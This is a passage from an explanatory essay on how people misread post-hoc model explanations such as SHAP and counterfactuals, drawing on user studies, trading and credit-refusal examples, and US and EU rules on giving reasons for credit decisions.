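She could also turn the list into a rule for the next case, such as "sell after a fall like this one". In the momentum model $ab^2$, momentum ($a$) of 2 and volatility ($b$) of 1 each get a Shapley value of 1 from a zero reference. If volatility halves the next day and momentum stays at 2, momentum's Shapley value drops to 0.25. The first day's list was correct, but it didn't show that momentum's effect depends on volatility.

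### Data scientists who missed planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanations to examine a model. Five used SHAP with boosted decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve per feature and is simple enough to read without a post-hoc explainer. Both models predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000.

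The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, and they built six of these into the task:

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The age of 10% of the high earners became 38, the average | 4 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
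| Redundant features | Two features both recorded education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours became four broad bands | 3 |
| Too few examples | A question asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average. This may overstate their ability to spot problems, because the questions about outdated data and too few examples hinted at what was wrong. For the other four, participants had to notice something odd in a chart, and they did so in only 11 of 44 cases, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

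One participant noticed that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." The participant mistook a fault in the data for a real pattern. This happened with the GAM, so a readable model doesn't prevent the error.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows they paid some attention to the content. But they were about as confident in the explanations as those who saw the correct charts, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready.

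Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score in the chart that explained a single decision, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Participants often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

However, every participant saw explanations of some kind, so the study can't show that people would have been more careful without them. Some who judged the model ready relied on its accuracy figures and their own experience. Participants also weren't going to use the model, and in the survey they couldn't explore the data themselves.

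### Feeling sure of how a model works

People often think they understand a bicycle or a crossbow until someone asks them to explain how it works. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP creates the same illusion in people acting as private lenders.

Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest from seven features. Details that raised the risk were shaded red and those that lowered it blue, and participants could point at a cell to see the exact effect. They could also load new requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

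At several stages, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant that they thought they understood which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant that they also understood the size of the effects and how features interacted. The average ratings were:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
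| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. On the eight-question test, they averaged 2.66 correct answers and participants with a moderator averaged 2.85, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing.

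Some of the final drop may be a reaction to a poor result. The fall among moderated participants after they wrote down their understanding is better evidence of an illusion, because nobody had yet told them how well they were doing. The test was also fairly strict, since most questions asked participants to pick the correct risk range out of five. Participants knew something about the model, but less than they thought. Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone who hadn't seen the explanations, so it isn't clear how much SHAP helped.

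Six participants who talked through their thinking turned single cases into rules. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then found a borrower who didn't fit this rule. Another concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed the effect of gender. Some assumed that if one more dependant lowered the risk, another would lower it further. When a case didn't fit, they called the AI illogical instead of questioning their rule.

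*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) found a similar gap between how predictable people think a program is and how well they can predict it. In the experiment, 200 people predicted whether a program would classify short restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Some saw a heatmap of how much each word had mattered, some saw the same numbers as bars, and others saw no explanation. People who saw heatmaps found the program more predictable than those who saw bars, but the format made no significant difference to how well they predicted its outputs. When the researchers made the program more random, people's predictions got worse, yet they rated it about as predictable as before.

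Schuff and colleagues report that, after adjustment for their other ratings, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. In the same analysis, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it better. This second result is hard to rely on, because the simple correlation between the two was only 0.05 and the questionnaires in the analysis overlapped heavily. A trader's sense that she understands her model is therefore weak evidence that she can predict its next signal.

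### Following advice because it comes with reasons

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied how explanations affect people's decisions about whether to follow an AI's recommendation. They used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase that benefit and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

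Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal and colleagues note that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than both the people alone and the best human-AI team. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their decisions, even an uninformative explanation.

We can see how the two effects balance for a yes-or-no decision. Let $p$ be the share of the AI's advice that is right, and let $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ be how much an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice. Then

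$$\text{change in accuracy}=p\,\Delta_{\text{right}}-(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and people already accept most of its correct advice. If an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 2 percentage points and of wrong advice by 8, the gain and the loss in accuracy are both 1.6 points. Accuracy stays the same, although people have become worse at rejecting wrong advice. If the explanation makes people agree blindly, so that acceptance of both kinds rises by 5 points, accuracy rises by 3 points. For a trading model that is right 55% of the time, the same rise in acceptance improves accuracy by only half a point.

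Unlike those experiments, *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) used explanations deliberately designed to mislead. It presents a method for generating such explanations of a black box and shows, in a study with domain experts, that they could lead users to trust a problematic model.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs very closely without revealing its biases. Suppose a trading model sells whenever a faulty data feed sends a zero, and the feed nearly always fails on volatile days. The rule "sell when volatility is high" might match 97% of the model's decisions but leave out the fault. A risk manager who saw the rule and its 97% score would probably approve the model. The manager would be mistaking a partial explanation for a complete one, and a high fidelity score makes that error more tempting.

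### Whether expertise protects people

None of these experiments gave experts and lay people the same task, so we can't calculate how much expertise helps. The closest comparison is Kaur and colleagues' survey, which included data scientists with different amounts of experience. Those who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use.

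Experience gave only modest protection. Its correlation with confidence was −0.27 for the model and −0.17 for the explanations. The paper calls these correlations strong, but experience accounts for only about 7% and 3% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years of experience noticed no problems in the manipulated charts. Another, with only two months, was worried by the spike for people in their late thirties and realized that these people would grow older while the model stayed the same.

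Professional fraud analysts were more confident when they had explanations, but their decisions were no better. Lakkaraju and Bastani also used explanations to mislead people who knew the subject of the decisions.

An "expert" may be a data scientist who knows how models fail or a trader who knows how markets behave, and each may miss what the other would notice. A trader who has never used SHAP could easily mistake a 25-point attribution for a 25% chance. A data scientist might read the attribution correctly but not know that the company had just paid a large dividend, which normally lowers the share price.

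Knowledge of a field also makes it easier to invent a story for whatever the list contains. One of the data scientists justified the model's treatment of widowed people by reasoning that they were more likely to inherit assets. An experienced trader could invent a similar story for momentum or volatility and would probably find either one convincing.

### What the experiments can tell us about investors

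The lending experiment is the closest of these studies to retail investing, but its participants didn't decide whom to lend to and had no money at stake. Portelli's novices didn't have to make a trade. These studies support the idea that a small investor could be more confident in a trading model than she should be, but they don't show how often she would follow a bad signal or how much she would lose.

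The effects found in other tasks may differ in size when people have their own money at stake. Someone about to risk her savings may read an explanation more carefully than an online participant paid £3.75 for the session. But she may also be looking for a reason to make a trade she already wants to make, and a list of drivers could give her one.

Investors also get much poorer feedback. In the lending experiment, people learned within minutes which of their predictions were wrong. The profit or loss on one trade doesn't reliably show whether the signal behind it was good. An investor would need about 600 independent signals to have an 80% chance of telling a model that is right 55% of the time from a coin toss, using the usual 5% significance threshold. At one signal a week, that would take nearly 12 years. Until then, a convincing explanation may influence her more than the model's record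 does.

Schuff and colleagues cite one encouraging study of a related task, stock-price prediction, in which explanations improved people's estimates of whether a classifier's outputs were correct. An investor needs this ability, though estimating whether an output is correct is still easier than deciding what to do with her money.

### When a language model writes the explanation

An investor may soon get a paragraph instead of a list. Paterakis and colleagues propose using language-model agents to turn technical results into narratives suited to each reader. This could reduce some forms of over-reading, since a text has room to state the reference or to warn that the drivers aren't causes. But fluent text can also remove the little warning that readers got from the numbers.

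Suppose the firm explained the "sell" signal five times. The attribution for the price fall averaged +25 but ranged from +12 to +31. The attribution for volatility averaged +15, ranged from +9 to +27, and was higher than the price fall's in some runs. A language model might write: "The model recommends selling because the share has lost momentum in an increasingly nervous market."

The sentence leaves out the ranges, the reference, the other 38 features and the one-in-five chance the model gives that the share won't fall. It also adds to the record, which shows that volatility is high but not that it is increasing or that anyone is nervous. "Because" is correct as an explanation of the model's recommendation, but a reader can easily take it as an explanation of the market. These changes are more serious because the trader would remember the sentence more easily than the numbers.

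A firm has to check such a text against the attributions, and the attributions against the model. For the first check, it can list every feature, sign, ranking and number in the text and look for each in the record. It should also flag claims about causes or trends that the record can't support. The second check matters because a text can report the attributions perfectly and still mislead if they don't reflect how the model made its decision.

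A more careful version would be: "The model puts the chance of a fall at 80%, compared with 30% on an average day last year. The recent price fall and high volatility account for most of the difference, but which of the two ranks higher varies between runs." This is duller and a little longer, but it keeps the uncertainty about ranking, which matters most to a trader who wants to name one main reason.

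There is little evidence about how far people trust these texts, and Portelli's study doesn't show whether the added text made novices too trusting. Schuff and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, because changing only how the numbers looked changed how well people thought they could predict the program.

When a language model makes the decision itself and then gives its own reasons, there is no list of attributions to compare those reasons with. Sarkar (2024) argues that these accounts aren't really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. He suggests calling them "exoplanations" and using them to encourage critical thinking instead of to understand the model. A trader could still test the model's arguments against the market, but she shouldn't assume that they describe how it reached its answer.

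Explanations can mislead readers even when treated only as arguments. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one language model's written reasoning to other models, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, this raised agreement among the models from 25% to as much as 66%, but they also converged on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the questions right with no reasoning text, but only 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model.

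These readers were other models, and people might be harder to mislead. But 15 computer science and healthcare researchers also rated reasoning texts from four set-ups. Their ratings were more closely related to how consistently a text led models to the same answer than to how accurate those answers were. Pal and colleagues urge caution because there were only four set-ups. The raters also judged the texts without using them for a task, and many lacked the medical knowledge to check them. Retail investors who read a model's reasons for buying a share would often lack the knowledge to check those reasons too.

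### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations do sometimes help people notice that a model is wrong. They helped Ribeiro and colleagues' students see that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies, and some of the data scientists spotted the false ages. Both groups could recognize the errors because they already knew something about the subject, such as that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf or that people don't suddenly earn more at 38.

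Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turn this condition into a theoretical result. Let $f(X)$ be the right answer for a case $X$, and let $g(X)$ be the model's answer. The model makes an error when

$$f(X)\neq g(X).$$

Most explainers work only from $g$, so they can help people understand what the model does but can't help them find its errors unless they already know something about $f$. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge human intuition, and it can be anything from professional training to common sense about the task.

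For example, suppose an explanation attributes a "sell" signal mainly to a 50% fall in the share price. The trader knows that the company has just split each share into two, which halves the price without costing shareholders anything. She can reject the signal because the explanation shows that the model treated the split as an ordinary fall in price, which she might not have realized otherwise. But if she hadn't known about the split, the same explanation would have made the signal look well founded.

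The result assumes that the model has no further information that could improve its answer, and it applies only to one case at a time. A trader with no intuition about a signal can still learn from the model's past record that it often fails on days like the current one.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled what participants could know about the task. Participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers removed their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say these experiments support the theory but do not directly prove it.

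Checking an explanation against intuition is useful only if the intuition is good. Schuff and colleagues cite an image-classification study in which implausible explanations made people underestimate the system's accuracy, so intuition can lead people to reject sound advice. Few people have reliable intuitions about next week's share prices, so explanations are more likely to help a trader catch a data error, such as the share split, than judge whether a normal-looking signal will make money.

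### Making people think before they accept advice

Even someone with the right knowledge may not use it if she glances at a plausible list of drivers and moves on. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested a remedy called cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they can rely on an AI's advice. One version requires them to make their own prediction before they see the AI's. A trader would have to record "buy", "hold" or "sell", perhaps with a reason, before the model's signal and its drivers appeared.

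Writing down her own reason before she sees the model's makes it harder for her to adopt the model's reasons as her own. If she writes "hold, because the price only reflects the share split" and then sees a "sell" signal based on the price fall, she knows to check whether the split explains the fall. But writing her reason down doesn't give her knowledge she lacks, so it can't replace the intuition that Chen and colleagues require.

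According to Schuff and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people liked a system and how well they performed with it. A firm that chose its design by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with one that leads to worse decisions. The intervention that Buçinca and colleagues tested also had a greater effect on people who enjoy thinking hard. Schuff and colleagues describe a similar finding in education, where students learned more in active classes than in lectures but felt they had learned less, because they mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning.

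The lending experiment gives a rough idea of how long it takes to study explanations carefully. Participants with a moderator, who encouraged them to work carefully, spent about 28 minutes exploring the explanations, writing down their understanding and answering the test, while online participants spent about 14. On average, the moderated group's predictions were 1.07 risk ranges away from the model's, compared with 1.22 for the online group and 1.7 for guessing. The improvement over the online group was modest, and some of it may come from differences between the groups, since the researchers recruited the moderated participants at a university and the online participants through a crowdsourcing site.

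In the same experiment, 85% of the moderated participants and 69% of those online agreed that the procedure had helped them assess how well they understood the AI. A trading firm could use a shorter version to discourage traders from treating one explanation as a rule. After showing a trader the drivers of a signal, the firm could ask her, "What would the model recommend if volatility returned to normal?" Once she answered, it would run the model and show her the result.

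If answering the question took 30 seconds, a trader with 100 signals a day would spend 50 minutes on it, and she would probably start clicking through without thinking. The firm could ask it only for large or unusual trades. Someone who trades her own savings once a month would lose only half a minute each time, but an app that earns a fee on every trade has little reason to slow her down.

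## When one explanation is given as the reason for a credit refusal

A refused borrower usually gets a letter giving one or a few reasons, and she may spend months acting on them before she learns whether that was enough.

### From the score to the letter

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default, in per cent, as

$$R=2+0.1\,u+4\,m,$$

where $u$ is the percentage of her card limit that she is using and $m$ is the number of payments she has missed in the past two years. The lender approves anyone whose risk is 10% or lower. This applicant uses 90% of her limit and has missed two payments, so the model gives her a risk of 2 + 9 + 8 = 19%, and the lender refuses her.

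The lender runs an explainer to find reasons for the refusal letter. One explainer compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and another compares her with the average of people who only just qualified. Both use SHAP, which in a linear model calculates each feature's attribution as its weight times the difference between her value and the average.

| | Applicant | All applicants | People who only just qualified |
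|---|---|---|---|
| Card limit in use | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimated risk | 19% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Attribution to card use | – | +6 | +3 |
| Attribution to missed payments | – | +4.8 | +6 |

Suppose the lender reports only the top reason. If it uses the first explainer, it tells her that she is using too much of her card limit. She pays her cards down to the average of 30%, applies again and is refused at 13%. If it uses the second explainer, it tells her about the missed payments. She waits until both are more than two years old, applies again and is refused at 11%. By then she would have qualified if she had also cut her card use from 90% to 80%, but the lender never mentioned her cards.

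Both explanations are correct about the model, but neither tells the applicant what would get her approved.

### What a counterfactual tells the applicant

A counterfactual explanation gives her a change that would have worked. At least three are true here. The lender would have approved her if:

- she had used none of her card limit;
- she had missed one payment and used 40% of her limit;
- she had missed no payments and used 80% of her limit.

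Each of these gives her a target, which a ranked reason doesn't, but they lead to three different plans. Wachter and colleagues suggest looking for the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that produces the result she wants. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender weighs a missed payment against card use. If it adds up the changes and counts a missed payment as more than 40 points of card use, the first option is closest, and if it counts one as less, the third is.

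*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes two other common criteria. Sparsity favours changing few features, so it also picks the first option. Plausibility favours results that resemble real cases, which might rule that option out if hardly any customers leave their whole limit unused. Methods that use different criteria can produce very different explanations.

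A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval to an applicant who makes the change it describes. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a model's features don't map neatly onto real-world actions. If the model also uses savings, the applicant could empty hers to clear her cards and be refused for a new reason. The lender may also retrain the model or tighten its limit before she applies again.

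### How far counterfactual methods disagree

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, study how different algorithms explain the same decision. Brughmans also supplied an example to Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. It concerns one refused applicant from a public dataset called Australian Credit, which has 14 features. Nine methods looked for a change that would have led to approval, and eight found one:

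| Method | Features changed | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
| CBR | 2 | Bank account, time at residence |
| NICE (sparse) | 4 | Time at residence, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (proximity) | 5 | The same four, plus age |
| NICE (plausibility) | 7 | Age, time at residence, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
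| NICE (no criterion) | 8 | The same seven, plus job status |
| WIT | 14 | Everything, including sex |

This applicant would make other investments if she followed DiCE's explanation and open a bank account if she followed SEDC's. CBR's explanation includes the bank account but adds a much shorter time at her current residence. SEDC's result shows that the bank account alone was enough for approval, so an applicant who also acted on the second change might move house needlessly.

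Goethals and colleagues conclude from the example that a provider can bring any feature into the explanation by switching methods. That is true, but four of the 14 features, including sex, appear only in WIT's explanation, which changes every feature and would be useless as advice. It also gives the applicant an age of 278, so either the values are codes or the method has produced an impossible person. The more realistic worry is that a lender could choose between DiCE's explanation and SEDC's, because it could defend either. Goethals and colleagues add that Brughmans and colleagues confirmed the problem on multiple datasets and model types, and showed that a provider could include or exclude particular features.

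### When the lender picks the explanation

Having several correct explanations is useful when everyone wants the same thing, but a lender and a refused applicant may want different things, especially if the applicant suspects discrimination. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) assume that the lender wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. They argue that it has enough freedom to get both, even without targeting a particular explanation method, because there is no single true explanation to check its explanations against.

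Goethals and colleagues describe three ways a provider can choose which explanation to give. It can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random numbers until it likes the result. The explanation is technically correct in all three cases. Researchers have also shown that people who control a model or its data can deliberately make explanation methods produce misleading results, but a lender that only wants a convenient reason doesn't need to do this.

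A lender might have several motives for choosing one explanation over another. If its model favours one demographic group, it could tell a refused applicant that doubling her income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have too. It could give easy advice to customers it wants, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tell others to change their age or raise their income a lot. It could also make money from the choice. Barocas and colleagues, whom Goethals and colleagues cite, point out that a borrower who follows the advice will qualify at a particular interest rate. The lender can choose the advice that leads to the most profitable rate.

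These scenarios are not evidence that lenders behave this way. A lender can also make the same choice for a good reason, such as leaving out age because nobody can change it. An applicant who sees only the letter can't tell which motive the lender had.

Goethals and colleagues want regulators to make providers disclose their explanation method and settings, and call for independent audits. Disclosure would make it harder for a lender to switch methods from one applicant to the next. They accept that it wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since a lender could still pick a convenient method at the start and use it for everyone.

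### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, govern the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the reasons must be specific and must indicate the principal reason or reasons for the decision. Ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form is enough only if that reason meets this standard. CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data, quotes the bureau's reminder that the Official Commentary to Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the "actual reasons", even if an applicant may not see how they relate to her creditworthiness. In the earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau applied the duty to lenders that use complex algorithms.

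The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. That removed its advice on how the rule applies to complex models. Withdrawing a circular can't change a statute or a regulation, so the Act and Regulation B still require a lender to give specific, principal reasons. Lenders now have less official help in working out what that means for a neural network.

Regulation B doesn't prescribe an explanation method, and its commentary accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The card example used these two comparisons, and one pointed to missed payments while the other pointed to card use. The commentary was written with scorecards in mind, so how far it covers SHAP is debatable,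 but both letters could comply with its wording.

In the leading European case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court also mentioned telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to asking for a counterfactual, but it didn't choose among methods of finding one.

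Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so a lender and an applicant could disagree about whether the delay covers it.

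These rules require the reasons a lender gives to be the real ones, which means the explanation must be faithful. None of them requires a particular explainer or a test of whether the reasons stay the same on a second run. But a lender whose explainer gives a different top reason each time will struggle to show that the reasons it gave are the real ones.

### What supervisors have proposed

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, come closer to asking for such a test. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views in it are the writers' own and not official policy. They reviewed model risk management guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that only a couple explicitly mention explainability.

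Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that for critical decisions, supervisors could require either models that people can understand directly or sufficiently informative explainers. For complex models, they think firms may need several explainers. They would allow a model that falls slightly short of the standard if it clearly performs better than simpler ones and the firm adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests and human oversight. Using several explainers makes sense for a supervisor looking for faults, but the lender still has to decide which result to put in the letter. For ordinary consumers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour counterfactuals.

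Supervisors could also run explainers themselves. In *Project Noor* (2025), the BIS is developing a prototype for this with regulators in Hong Kong and Britain. The project was still under way in August 2025 and isn't meant to set standards. A tool like this could reduce the incentive problem, because the lender wouldn't be the only one choosing the method.

### Whether consumers can spot a wrong refusal

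The strongest argument for giving a short, specific reason is that people can check it. If a lender cites a debt that an applicant never had, she can prove it wrong, whereas a page of attributions might make the mistake hard to find. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of checking in an experiment with 8,860 adults for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

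Each participant judged five invented credit decisions and earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. In the first refusal, the algorithm had used a debt collection record that the applicant's profile showed to be false. In the second, it refused someone who earned £180,000 and used only 11% of the available credit, because it considered only debt collection. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

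The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but didn't show how the algorithm used it. The second listed only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

| | All the data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
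|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Nearly everyone caught the false record, so giving a specific reason seems to help people contest factual mistakes. Explaining the algorithm's logic made people worse at noticing its flaws, even though they felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it was sensible, though they didn't design the experiment to test this.

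The second and third refusals were also less clearly wrong than the first. Belton and colleagues counted them as errors because, according to their own simplified model, the algorithm had wrongly predicted a missed payment. A cautious lender might still turn down someone with a recent debt collection, whatever her salary. The experiment had no group that received no explanation, so its results can be used to compare the four kinds with one another but not to tell whether any of them works better than giving none.

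The result is awkward for lenders because people over-read the explanations even though the algorithm was a small decision tree, so the explanations didn't have the disagreements and instability that affect SHAP and LIME. With a post-hoc explanation, the stated reason could also be wrong about the model.

### Whether a readable model would solve the problem

A lender could avoid explainers by using a model that people can read. The applicant with the card debt could then see the formula, work out that she needs to lose nine points, and choose how to do it. Goethals and colleagues recommend giving such models more attention where the stakes are high, and say they don't currently see a manipulation problem with them.

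That seems too optimistic, because the model in the card example is already readable, and the lender could still choose between two "main" reasons by changing the reference. With a readable model, anyone who has the formula can see what the model computes and what the letter left out, but the formula doesn't settle which part of the sum deserves to be called the reason.

Lenders may not want to publish the formula, and Barocas and colleagues describe a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. The formula also would not be enough by itself. The Court of Justice requires an explanation that people can understand, and in the British experiment, participants who saw the exact rule were the worst at challenging the algorithm's logic. Auditors and consumer advisers would probably gain more from a readable model than most applicants would.

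The other objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. If a complex model predicts default better, a lender using a readable one will refuse more people who would have repaid or lend to more who won't. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take this trade-off seriously, but they also cite a Canadian report's view that complex models aren't always more accurate. They suggest, among other things, requiring developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. This is a reasonable way to settle the question for each lender, and it puts the burden of proof on the developers, who have the data.

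Whichever model it uses, the lender can easily check its letter before sending it by changing the feature it plans to name and rerunning the model. In the card example, the lender would have found that neither reason was enough by itself, and it could have told the applicant about both.
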